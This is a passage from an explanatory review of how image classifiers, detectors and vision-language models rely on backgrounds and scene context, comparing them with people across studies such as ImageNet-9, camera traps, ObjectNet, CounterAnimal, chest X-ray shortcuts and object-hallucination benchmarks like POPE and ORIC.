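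A map may also be accurate for one network but misleading about another. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a picture contained a closed outline among other lines. It is hard to work out what each small area of a picture contributes to a ResNet-50's decision, so they made maps with a related network, BagNet-33, which can use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels. BagNet-33 was right almost 90% of the time. Its maps showed that it often recognised an open outline by the loose end of a short line, since the distracting lines in the training images were all longer.

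The maps had revealed a shortcut that could solve the task, but the ResNet-50 apparently didn't rely on it. When Funke and colleagues added shorter distracting lines, BagNet-33 failed and the ResNet-50 still did well.

### Comparing models with people

The same experiment shows why a high score doesn't imply that a network solves a task the way people do. The ResNet-50 recognised 99.95% of the outlines correctly, compared with about 88% for people, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when Funke and colleagues changed the width or colour of the lines. This suggests that the network had not learned what a closed outline is. The researchers warn that people easily assume a machine solves a problem the way they would.

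A fair comparison needs conditions as similar as possible, beginning with viewing time. The people who mistook the zebra for something else saw the picture for 80 milliseconds, while a classifier has the whole picture available and no equivalent of a brief look. Funke and colleagues recommend stating such differences and accounting for them in the design and analysis. When they made the conditions of an earlier object-recognition study more equal, the difference it had reported between people and machines disappeared.

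How researchers combine people's answers also matters. In *CounterCount*, 25 people saw each image for a few seconds, and the majority's answer counted as the human answer. If each person were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so the advantage is usually smaller, but a panel's score still isn't a typical person's score.

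People and models should also get the same instructions. A VLM might take a fifth leg for a flaw in the picture and assume that the question is about a normal cow. To test whether a hint would help, *CounterCount* told both the models and a new group of people that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw. Other differences are harder to remove. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people, unlike algorithms, get tired, and that a driver looking for pedestrians can't set aside their other knowledge about pedestrians.

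Even under equal conditions, a failure may not show that an ability is missing. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) borrows cognitive science's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who can multiply may still get a sum wrong in a noisy room. Similarly, a VLM may be able to count legs but fail on the cow because the image is too small. A tester can check this by changing the size. Vo and colleagues showed each image at three resolutions and found little difference, so low resolution probably wasn't the main cause of the errors.

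*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Giving people the same test as the machines helps correct this. When Vo and colleagues did so with a time limit, people's accuracy ranged from about 45% to 96%.

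## How much do image classifiers and detectors depend on the background?

The answer varies with how dependence is defined. Xiao and colleagues got 3%, 35% and 87.5% from three measures on the same set of pictures. Most of the well-known measurements, including theirs, date from 2018 to 2020, so the networks tested are old. But researchers still use many of the pictures and still disagree about how to interpret such results.

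### ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues call their altered photographs ImageNet-9, after the nine object classes in them. The table shows how accurately a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered pictures of these classes classified each version. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| Version of the picture | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 89.9% |
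| Object on plain black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from one particular wrong class | 71.2% |
| Background with a black hole in the shape of the object | 55.8% |
| Background with a strip of itself over the object | 43.6% |
| Background with a black rectangle over the object | 34.0% |

The network did worse with a misleading background, chosen at random, than with a plain black one. It scored 14.3 points lower with random backgrounds than with backgrounds from the right class, a difference called the background gap.

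For a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the gap was only 6.0 points. It correctly classified just 17.8% of the backgrounds with a strip over the object. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations for the smaller gap. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by 2.3 points, and training on more images hardly changed it. They left the rest of the difference as an open question.

The 35% figure is the share of pictures that a network labelled correctly in the original but incorrectly when the object was placed on a random background. It is probably an overestimate of how often the network needed the background. The network was trained on fewer images, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 74% even when the new background came from the same class as the object, so cutting and pasting may explain a good part of the 35%.

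The 3% is the share of original photographs in which the background misled the same network. In these cases, the network gave the same wrong answer for the whole picture as for the background alone, but recognised the object against a different background. The share is small because the background of an ordinary photograph usually suggests the right answer.

The 87.5% figure is a worst case, because Xiao and colleagues searched for the most harmful background for each object. For seven objects in eight, at least one background made the network misclassify the object as the background's class. The most misleading insect background made it classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects, but most insect backgrounds had this effect far less often.

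More accurate networks generally had smaller gaps. Among five networks trained on ImageNet, the gap was 13.6 points for the least accurate and 7.8 for the most accurate. But the more accurate networks also tended to classify more pictures correctly from the background alone. When Sehwag and colleagues covered the object with a white patch, a small ResNet-18 still picked the right label out of 1,000 for 0.9% of the pictures, and the most accurate network did so for 5.9%. Both trends can hold because a network can learn more from the background and still not rely on it when the object is clear.

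### Camera traps

Swapping backgrounds on a computer leaves traces that may cause a network to make errors. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used real photographs instead. In their opening example, a commercial image-labelling service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

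Beery and colleagues ran a systematic test with pictures from camera traps, which biologists leave outdoors to photograph any animal that sets off a heat or motion sensor. The camera doesn't move, so the background stays nearly the same for months, and no photographer chooses a good angle. They trained a classifier on pictures of 15 kinds of animal from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures of the same kinds of animal from those places and from nine others.

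The classifier mislabelled 19.1% of the animals in the familiar places and 41.0% in the new ones. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested it on pictures cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping removed more than half of the errors in both, but the error rate was still 2.4 times as high in the new places. The wider background can't explain the remaining difference, because cropping had removed it. The lighting, the camera's angle and the vegetation inside the crop may all contribute. The overall mix of species probably doesn't explain the difference, because it was similar in the two sets.

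More pictures from the same ten places did not solve the problem. Accuracy on cropped animals in new places was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

The ability to find animals transferred to new places better than the ability to name them. Detectors scored about 77% in familiar places and 71% in new ones on a standard measure that accounts for both missed animals and false alarms. Camera traps often take several pictures in a row, and when Beery and colleagues used the detector's most confident answer from each series, it scored about 85% in both familiar and new places. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) therefore proposed using one general detector everywhere and training only the classifier on a small set of local pictures. Researchers are still studying the problem; *WildIng* (2026),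 for example, evaluates a wildlife model on the pictures from the Southwest and on others from the Serengeti.

### An elephant in the living room

*The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) describes experiments with objects pasted into photographs. In one, the researchers moved an elephant around a photograph of a living room and ran a detector on each version. The detector missed the elephant in many positions, and in one it reported a chair. It also sometimes stopped detecting a cup and a book that the elephant didn't touch.

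To find out how common this is, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. At each position, they matched the detector's boxes around the original objects with those it had drawn before, and calculated the average overlap between boxes with the same label. The overlap fell below 50% at 20.6% of the positions, but at only 4.5% when they left out positions where the pasted object covered any part of another object. With a stricter threshold of 95%, the figures were 53.7% and 9%.

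Most of the disturbance therefore came from the elephant hiding other objects, which would also make them harder for a person to recognize. The rest is harder to excuse, but not all of it comes from expectations about which objects occur together. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes and then discards the weaker ones. If the elephant removes one box, another that would have been discarded may survive and displace a third, so the effect can spread across the picture. The pasted edges may also look unlike anything in the training images.

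Rosenfeld and colleagues give a more direct example of how surrounding pixels can change a label. A detector mistook a partly visible cat for a zebra, and still did so when they blanked everything outside the cat's bounding box. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog".

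### ObjectNet and how to crop it

ObjectNet, a dataset by Barbu and colleagues, contains 50,000 phone photographs that paid workers took of objects in unusual positions and settings. It shares 113 of its 313 categories with ImageNet, and on these the networks of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, pointed out that ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, while many of ObjectNet's show a cluttered room. A classifier gives one label to the whole picture, so it may be marked wrong for naming a different object in the scene. Borji drew a box around the target object in all 18,574 photographs from the categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet and ran six networks on the boxes alone. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the whole photographs. Accuracy on bananas, for example, rose from 27% to 70%.

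Borji didn't have the original code, and his networks did worse on whole photographs than Barbu and colleagues had reported. Compared with their results, cropping recovered only about 10 to 15 points of the lost accuracy. Borji estimates that even a gain of 30 points would leave a gap of at least 15 points, which he attributes to unusual viewpoints, rotations, hidden parts and other difficulties.

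The improvement from cropping is ambiguous because a crop not only removes the background but also removes rival objects and makes the target larger in the network's input. ObjectNet shows convincingly that networks do badly on everyday photographs, but it is poor evidence of how much of the loss is due to backgrounds.

### Does training on the web help?

CLIP was trained on web pictures that show objects in far more settings than ImageNet does. It also did much better than ImageNet classifiers on several altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, and many researchers concluded that it relied less on misleading cues. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that those versions had been designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, so they built a dataset called CounterAnimal around the weaknesses of CLIP.

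One study sorted animal photographs from the nature website iNaturalist by background and measured one CLIP model's accuracy for each animal on each background. It kept 45 animals for which accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, along with the best and worst background for each. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

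Other CLIP models also did worse on the second group, and the table gives some of their results. ViT is the type of network, and the letters after it give its size, from B (the smallest here) to bigG. LAION-2B contains about five times as many pictures as LAION-400M. For DFN-2B, a filtering program removed pictures that matched their captions poorly.

| Encoder | Training data | Best background | Worst background | Drop |
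|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Five times as much data reduced the drop by only one point for the smallest encoder, probably because the extra pictures repeat the usual pairings of animal and place. Better data and larger encoders helped considerably more.

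Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP models on CounterAnimal. That comparison is less informative than it looks, because the images were selected to target CLIP's weaknesses, a bias that Wang and colleagues say was deliberate. Other models will tend to do better on such a test even if they are no more robust. The earlier tests favored CLIP in the same way. The comparisons among CLIP models are more trustworthy, especially those that leave out models with the same architecture or training data as the one used for the selection.

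Evidence from other tests is mixed. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset on water but only 70.1% on land. A modified version trained on 12 million pictures was less sensitive to the background than the original, which was trained on 400 million. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise only to a background feature that often accompanies loggerhead turtles. Accuracy on these turtles fell by 54 points for CLIP, compared with 74 for a ResNet-50 and 35 for an EfficientNet, both ordinary classifiers. This result covers only one class.

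*From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists misleading visual cues better than linear classifiers do, and that larger versions of CLIP resist them even better. CLIP does worse when a label is ambiguous, such as "crane", or when a picture contains writing.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating the encoder and the classifier as one. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares how well 89 models do on pictures without the usual cues, given their performance on pictures with them. CLIP's result became much worse when researchers kept its encoder unchanged and trained a new final layer on ImageNet, so the difference must lie in how the final step used the encoder's vectors. Models also tend to struggle with the same classes. The correlation between two models' losses, class by class, averaged 0.69.

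### Which mistakes does the background cause?

The two groups in CounterAnimal can differ in more than their backgrounds. For example, flamingos photographed against the sky are usually flying rather than wading. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined individual mistakes to see how much this matters. They blocked groups of similar patches inside CLIP one at a time and measured how much the picture's match with the predicted label weakened. If the most important patches lay mainly outside the object, they counted the mistake as background-driven.

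On CounterAnimal, their CLIP model mislabelled 32.1% of the pictures with favourable backgrounds and 46.6% of those with unfavourable ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Only 6.2% and 7.3% of these mistakes were background-driven, or 2.0% and 3.4% of all the pictures in each group, so background-driven mistakes account for about 1.4 points of the gap. Across the whole set, 60% of the mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

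This is a serious challenge to the usual reading of CounterAnimal, but the 1.4 points are better understood as a minimum. The method detects when a background supports the wrong answer, but it can miss errors caused by the lack of a background that supports the right one. Suppose CLIP recognises a blurry polar bear only when there is snow. If the bear is on grass, CLIP may call it another kind of bear because of its shape. The important patches would then be on the animal, even though the missing snow caused the error.

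Agarwal and colleagues also built a set of images that gave them more control over each factor. They started with photographs of 33 kinds of object and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, including a beach and a kitchen. The same CLIP model's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The editing itself may explain part of the drop, since the comparison is with unedited photographs. Mistakes driven by the background rose to 15.6% of all mistakes, but confusions between similar classes were still much more common.

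They then shrank the objects and tested 18 encoders, six of which are in the table. The last two columns show background-driven mistakes as a percentage of all the pictures, calculated by multiplying each encoder's error rate by the share of its mistakes that were background-driven.

| Encoder | Correct, normal size | Correct, shrunk | Background-driven mistakes, normal size | Background-driven mistakes, shrunk |
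|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 22.1% | 7% | 30% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 28.3% | 7% | 22% |
| LAION-2B, ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 33.5% | 7% | 22% |
| DFN-5B, ViT-H/14 | 63.2% | 38.2% | 6% | 18% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-SO/14 | 63.3% | 36.9% | 9% | 27% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/32 | 54.8% | 25.6% | 16% | 34% |

Google's SigLIP 2 models, released in 2025, are the newest encoders here. The larger of the two is more accurate than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 but made background-driven mistakes slightly more often, so more accurate encoders do not always rely less on the background. Among both the SigLIP 2 models and the CLIP models trained on the DataComp-1B dataset, encoders that cut the image into larger patches made more background-driven mistakes, perhaps because a large patch mixes the object with its surroundings.

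People also rely more on the setting when an object is small, so the rise for small objects isn't necessarily a fault. The setting in these pictures was often chosen to be unhelpful, so relying on it led to more mistakes than it would in ordinary photographs.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, removed the background before classification. A segmentation program divided each picture into objects, and the encoder then classified only the relevant one. Accuracy came close to 100% on Waterbirds and on the ImageNet-9 pictures with random backgrounds, so these encoders can evidently recognise most of the objects when they are shown alone. But one of the researchers' methods chose the object that best matched the correct label, which a real user wouldn't know. This method also gives the encoder several chances to be right, so its scores are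 an upper limit.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily as the background scene becomes less related in meaning to the object. The controls are the same objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds.

### Chest X-rays

Medical images contain traces of where and how they were taken. The pneumonia network that could recognise the hospital comes from a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues, who used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could tell these two sources apart more than 99.9% of the time.

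Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5. Sorting the X-rays from the two systems by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both systems reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 at the third system, Indiana University.

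The drop could have had other causes, such as different patients or equipment, so Zech and colleagues varied how common pneumonia was in the training data. When they made it ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better at those two hospitals than a network trained on equal rates, but no better in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue, because the researchers changed only how well the hospital predicted pneumonia.

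During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained networks to detect the disease using X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Alex DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks trained this way did much worse at new hospitals. Attribution maps often highlighted the edges of the picture and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues warned that a test at another hospital may not reveal this shortcut, since it may work there too.

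Networks can also use cues that aren't visible marks. In late 2024, Brandon Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer (AUC 0.73) or refried beans (AUC 0.63). A knee is unlikely to show what a patient eats or drinks, so the networks had presumably picked up other differences between the patients or the clinics. Cropping would not remove such differences if they affect the whole image.

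## How do people and models compare when an object is out of place?

When a network mislabels a cow on a beach, people who only glimpsed the picture might make the same mistake. The best way to find out is to show people and models the same images.

### Objects and backgrounds apart

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, made two sets of pictures from ImageNet. One set showed only the object, cropped to a box, and the other showed only the background, with a black rectangle over the object. They trained a separate copy of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on each set. They merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127 so that people could remember them all. Volunteers who knew these classes spent about two minutes on each picture choosing their five best guesses.

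| | People, first guess right | AlexNet, first guess right | People, right within five | AlexNet, right within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 81.3% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| Background only | 18.4% | 41.7% | 39.8% | 73.8% |

People did somewhat better than the network with the object alone, but the network did more than twice as well as people with the background alone. Zhu and colleagues conclude that networks put more emphasis on context than people do. But their network had trained on 289,031 pictures with the object blacked out, and the volunteers had no such practice. In a harder version with all 1,000 classes, the network trained on backgrounds classified 14.4% of the backgrounds correctly, while one trained on ordinary photographs classified only 3.8% correctly. The result therefore shows that backgrounds contain a lot of information that a network can learn to use,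 but it is much weaker evidence of how far an ordinary network relies on them.

*Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* suggests why people might separate information about an object from information about its background more easily than networks do. A network usually learns from still pictures, and those pictures may never include a kitchen without a microwave. People often watch an object leave a scene or move across a still background, so they can learn what the object and the background look like separately.

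### Giant toothbrushes

People use the scene when they search for something, and one experiment found that this caused them to miss objects that networks detected. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) gave 60 students one second to look for a named object, such as a toothbrush, in a computer-generated scene. Half the scenes contained the object, and in a third of those it was in its usual place but three to four times its proper size for the scene.

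The students found giant objects less often than objects of normal size, even though a bigger object should be easier to find. Their detection sensitivity (d′) was 1.68 for giant objects and 2.09 for normal ones. The object's size on the screen was not the problem, because the students found a toothbrush nearly every time when the researchers enlarged the whole scene, which made the toothbrush as big on the screen as the giant one but kept it in proportion to the sink beside it.

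Even when an eye tracker showed that the students' gaze had landed on the object or within two degrees of it, they missed 24% of the giant objects and 12% of the normal ones. Another 105 people saw the giant objects alone on a grey background. For 30 of the 42 objects, more than 80% of these people could name the object. The students in the main experiment still missed 29% of the giant versions of those 30 objects and 16% of the normal ones.

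Eckstein and colleagues then ran three object detectors on 12 of the scenes and 31 similar ones. The detectors gave the target object at least as high a probability when it was too big as when it was the normal size. This insensitivity to size can help in finding oversized objects, but it also led to a different error. One detector gave a 50% probability that a computer keyboard near someone's hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was five times as large as the hand. People who saw such pictures for one second rarely made this mistake.

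To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that a large set of photographs contains 100 phones of normal size, one giant model of a phone, and 50 keyboards and other objects that look like phones at a glance but are much too big. A viewer who ignores everything of the wrong size misses one phone and avoids 50 false alarms. This strategy is sensible in the real world, where giant phones are rare, but in an experiment where a third of the targets are giant, the viewer would miss that third.

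Eckstein and colleagues demonstrated the false alarms with only five photographs, which they chose because a detector had made errors on them. These photographs illustrate how the prior helps, but not how often it does. The students' misses are much better established.

### How much context people need

Zhang and colleagues marked the target object's position with a box before each photograph appeared, so people didn't have to search for it. People then saw the photograph, usually for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word to name the object. The finding that seeing the whole photograph helps people recognize tiny objects came from this set of ten experiments. The rest of the set varied what the context contained and when it appeared.

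The context didn't have to be sharp to help. In photographs of 1,024 by 1,280 pixels, blurring everything except the object had no measurable effect until the blur's standard deviation exceeded 8 pixels. At 32 pixels, people did no better than when they saw the object alone. The arrangement of the context mattered more. When the researchers cut the photograph into four pieces and shuffled all but the piece with the object, people did as well as before, but they did worse with 16 or 64 pieces. A texture with the scene's colours and patterns but no recognisable things slightly hurt performance. People therefore seem to use the rough layout of the scene, not just its colours.

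The context also works quickly. Showing it alone for 25 milliseconds and then the object alone helped people, and with 100 milliseconds of context they did as well on small objects as when both appeared together. Davenport's viewers gained nothing from a scene shown separately, but in that study half a second passed between the two pictures. The new result suggests that people can combine a scene with an object that follows it. It doesn't show whether the scene helped people see the object or guess what it was, because they could have typed the right answer either way.

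Zhang and colleagues gave the same pictures to three networks. Their own network, CATNet, has one stream for the object and one for the context. DeepLab assigns a label to every pixel, and YOLO3 is an object detector. The table shows average accuracy in each experiment. Accuracies can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the experiments used different mixes of object sizes.

| What varied | People | CATNet | DeepLab | YOLO3 |
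|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the object | 58% | 48% | 52% | 26% |
| Amount of context | 58% | 48% | 45% | 25% |
| Blur of the context | 47% | 42% | 37% | 13% |
| Blur of the object | 49% | 39% | 42% | 14% |
| Texture in place of the context | 39% | 34% | 31% | 13% |
| Shuffled pieces | 48% | 41% | 38% | 13% |
| Object pasted into another photograph | 43% | 44% | 39% | 19% |

People were usually more accurate, even though they could type any word and the networks chose from 55 labels. CATNet's accuracy varied across conditions much as people's did, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.95. YOLO3's correlations were between 0.66 and 0.87. Small objects are harder for both people and models, so the accuracy of any system that does worse on them will correlate with people's to some extent, which makes these correlations weaker evidence of a shared method.

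### Floating mugs and misplaced microwaves

In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built scenes in a simulated home so that they could test support, place and size separately. Their 15,773 test images covered 36 kinds of object. They lifted a mug 25 centimetres into the air, put a microwave in a bathroom, or made an object two to four times as large. In some images, the object was both floating and in an unlikely place. In others, they replaced everything around the object with grey or with random noise.

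In the experiment on these images, 400 people saw each image they were shown for 200 milliseconds, with the target object's position marked beforehand. Normal context helped them name objects, especially small ones, and each violation made them less accurate. A small floating object was slightly harder to name than the same kind of object with no context at all. When a small object was also in an unlikely place, accuracy fell well below the no-context level. Enlarged objects were also harder to name, even though they were easier to see. These people knew where the object was, unlike the students in the toothbrush experiment, who had to search for it, so a wrong size doesn't only make objects harder to find.

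Bomatter and colleagues compared people with CRTNet, a network they designed to use context selectively. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object together with its context, and estimates its confidence *p* in the first. Its final answer combines the two:

final prediction = *p* × (prediction from object) + (1 − *p*) × (prediction from object and context)

The context has little influence if *p* is 0.9 and a lot if *p* is 0.1. An observer who follows Bayes' rule behaves similarly, since a clear view of the object outweighs the prior.

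CRTNet was less accurate than people in the simulated home, particularly on small objects. Normal context added 4 percentage points to its accuracy, and every kind of violation reduced it, including wrong size, which had not reduced the accuracy of the older detectors. For small objects, CRTNet did worse with any violation than with no context. It had learned from real photographs, so part of its lower accuracy may come from the unfamiliar look of the simulation. Those photographs covered only 16 of the 36 kinds of object.

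Across 12 conditions, CRTNet's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.73 for Faster R-CNN, an object detector, and 0.36 for CATNet. But a version of CRTNet that answered from the object alone also reached 0.89. That version could hardly have used context as people do, so the correlation must partly reflect something else, perhaps the object's size or viewing angle.

Bomatter and colleagues also report accuracies on the earlier study's photographs with pasted objects. Below, a photograph is "fitting" if it originally showed the same kind of object as the one pasted into it. The accuracy gap between fitting and unfitting photographs corresponds to the background gap for ImageNet-9. DenseNet, a classifier, receives only the object and a few pixels around it.

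| Size of object | Viewer | Original photograph | Object only | Pasted, fitting | Pasted, unfitting | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2° | People | 66.8% | 38.9% | 48.6% | 22.3% | 26.3 |
| About 2° | CRTNet | 78.4% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 41.2% | 40.2 |
| About 2° | CATNet | 53.0% | 22.1% | 46.5% | 10.9% | 35.6 |
| About 2° | Faster R-CNN | 44.3% | 16.5% | 27.3% | 20.1% | 7.2 |
| About 2° | DenseNet | 45.4% | 46.4% | 42.3% | 39.7% | 2.6 |
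| About 8° | People | 88.7% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 59.0% | 11.7 |
| About 8° | CRTNet | 92.9% | 83.0% | 87.7% | 66.4% | 21.3 |
| About 8° | CATNet | 81.8% | 74.8% | 78.9% | 47.6% | 31.3 |
| About 8° | Faster R-CNN | 71.5% | 64.6% | 64.3% | 55.0% | 9.3 |
| About 8° | DenseNet | 74.9% | 74.9% | 67.2% | 63.5% | 3.7 |

People also show a substantial gap when they see a picture for a fifth of a second. Their gap is smaller than those of the two networks built to use context, but larger than Faster R-CNN's. So a small gap is not a sign of human-like vision, at least under these conditions. Faster R-CNN's small gap came with much lower accuracy on the original photographs.

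Pasting an object into a new photograph also affected people much more than CRTNet, even when the scene suited the object. For objects about 2 degrees in size, people's accuracy was 18 points lower in the new photograph than in the original, while CRTNet's was 3 points higher. The pasted object's edges and its size relative to its neighbours were often wrong, and CRTNet seems to have been less sensitive to these details than people were. This fits the difference between the students and the detectors in the toothbrush experiment.

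### Seeing what usually goes together

VLMs can make the opposite mistake and report an object that isn't there, which researchers call object hallucination. A model may describe a desk with a keyboard and add a mouse, because the two usually occur together. CHAIR, a measure that Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, counts such additions in captions:

CHAIR = mentioned objects that are not in the image ÷ all mentioned objects

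If a caption mentions a desk, a laptop, a keyboard, a lamp and a mouse, and only the mouse is missing from the picture, the CHAIR score is 20%. A model can lower its score by mentioning fewer things, so a lower score alone doesn't show that the model sees more accurately.

POPE, which Yifan Li and colleagues released in 2023, uses yes/no questions such as "Is there a mouse in the image?" For questions whose correct answer is "no", the researchers choose absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the whole collection, or from those that most often appear with the objects in the picture. Questions about this last group test most directly whether the model answers from context.

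Most objects in POPE's pictures are expected in those scenes, so a model can answer "yes" when asked about them without looking closely. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) added questions about objects that are present but unexpected. In one example, GPT-5 failed to report a prominent train in an office. In another, GPT-5 reported a sports ball on a baseball field that had none.

The researchers first took 50 questions from POPE, kept the pictures and the correct answers, and changed only the object named in each question. Four VLMs answered 96 to 100% of the original questions correctly but only 56 to 60% of the new ones, little better than guessing. The researchers chose the 50 replacements by hand, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how the models would do on typical pictures.

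The full test contains 2,000 questions about photographs. To find unexpected objects, the researchers gave GPT-5 a list of the larger things in a picture, but not the picture, and asked whether a smaller object would also be there. They kept the objects that GPT-5 wrongly said would not be there. To find plausible absent objects, they took a similar photograph and used CLIP to score how well each absent object matched it.

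| Model | Unexpected objects correctly reported | Plausible absent objects correctly denied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.6% | 84.7% |
| InternVL3-9B | 71.6% | 82.4% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 81.7% | 68.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 81.5% | 67.6% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 38.3% | 91.6% |

The models made different kinds of errors. GLM-4V missed most of the unexpected objects but rarely reported objects that weren't there, while Janus-Pro and LLaVA found more objects but reported almost a third of the absent ones as present. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL did best overall.

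Unexpected objects were often small, which could explain some of the misses. But GPT-5 also did worse on ORIC than on POPE with objects of similar size. It reported 68% of small objects in ORIC and 78% in POPE, and 84% of large objects in ORIC and 94% in POPE. The two benchmarks may also differ in other ways. For example, an absent object may look like something in the picture. One of the 50 hand-picked questions asked about a sheep in a picture of a cow, and a model that answered "yes" may have mistaken the cow for a sheep, regardless of the setting.

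A lower score on such questions also doesn't prove that the model sees unexpected objects less well. The invented viewers correctly said "yes" to 75% of fitting objects and 55% of unfitting ones when the objects were present, and wrongly said "yes" to 25% of fitting and 10% of unfitting ones when they were absent. Their d′ was about 1.4 for both kinds. They would score 82.5% on a test with only fitting present objects and unfitting absent ones, but 65% on a test like ORIC, which reverses the pairing. Their sensitivity is the same on both tests, but their expectations help them only on the first.

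When people checked 300 of the questions against the images, they found errors in 2%. A careful viewer can therefore answer nearly all of them from the images, so the models either extract too little from the image or give too much weight to their expectations. Li and colleagues attribute the models' mistakes to weak evidence from the object opposed by a strong expectation from the scene, which is consistent with both explanations.

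### Naming objects that do not fit

A yes/no question mentions the object, and that wording may affect the answer. Merlo and colleagues avoided this by marking a region of the picture and asking six VLMs to name what was in it. They had used an image generator to replace an object in each photograph with others of similar real-world size that varied in how closely they were related to the scene. For instance, a large piece of ham replaced a laptop in an office.

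The models named about 80% of the original objects correctly, about 50% of highly related replacements and about 40% of those with medium or low relatedness. The drop from 80% to 50% may be because the new objects were less common or harder to name. Poor fit alone can't explain it, because the highly related replacements suited the scene. The editing alone doesn't explain it either, since the models did just as well when the generator replaced a laptop with another laptop.

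Adding visual noise gave clearer evidence of the scene's influence. When noise covered everything except the object, the models got better at naming objects that didn't fit, and they improved further as the noise increased. Moderate noise over the object itself reduced accuracy to about 50% for the original objects and almost to zero for all replacements except those of the same kind. The models could apparently use the scene to guess the object, which worked only if the usual object was there.

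Merlo and colleagues then examined attention in one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B. Attention here means a set of weights inside the network that control how much each image patch contributes to the next word. They divided the total weight on the target object by the total weight on the context. This ratio was highest for objects that fitted the scene worst. It fell as fit improved, then rose again slightly for the objects that fitted best.

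They compare this U-shape with a 2024 eye-tracking study by Damiano and colleagues, in which people looked more at very expected and very unexpected objects than at those in between. The patterns are similar, but this U-shape is lopsided. The fitted curve for the edited photographs is 0.12 above its lowest point for the worst-fitting objects and only 0.01 above it for the best-fitting. In a second set of real, unedited photographs, where people had rated the fit, the rise towards the best-fitting objects is clearer but still much smaller than the fall from the worst-fitting (0.05 against 0.19).

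The model put extra attention weight on objects unrelated to the scene even when it went on to misname them, so something in the network responded to the mismatch. Merlo and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights are very different from eye movements.

### What one object suggests about a scene

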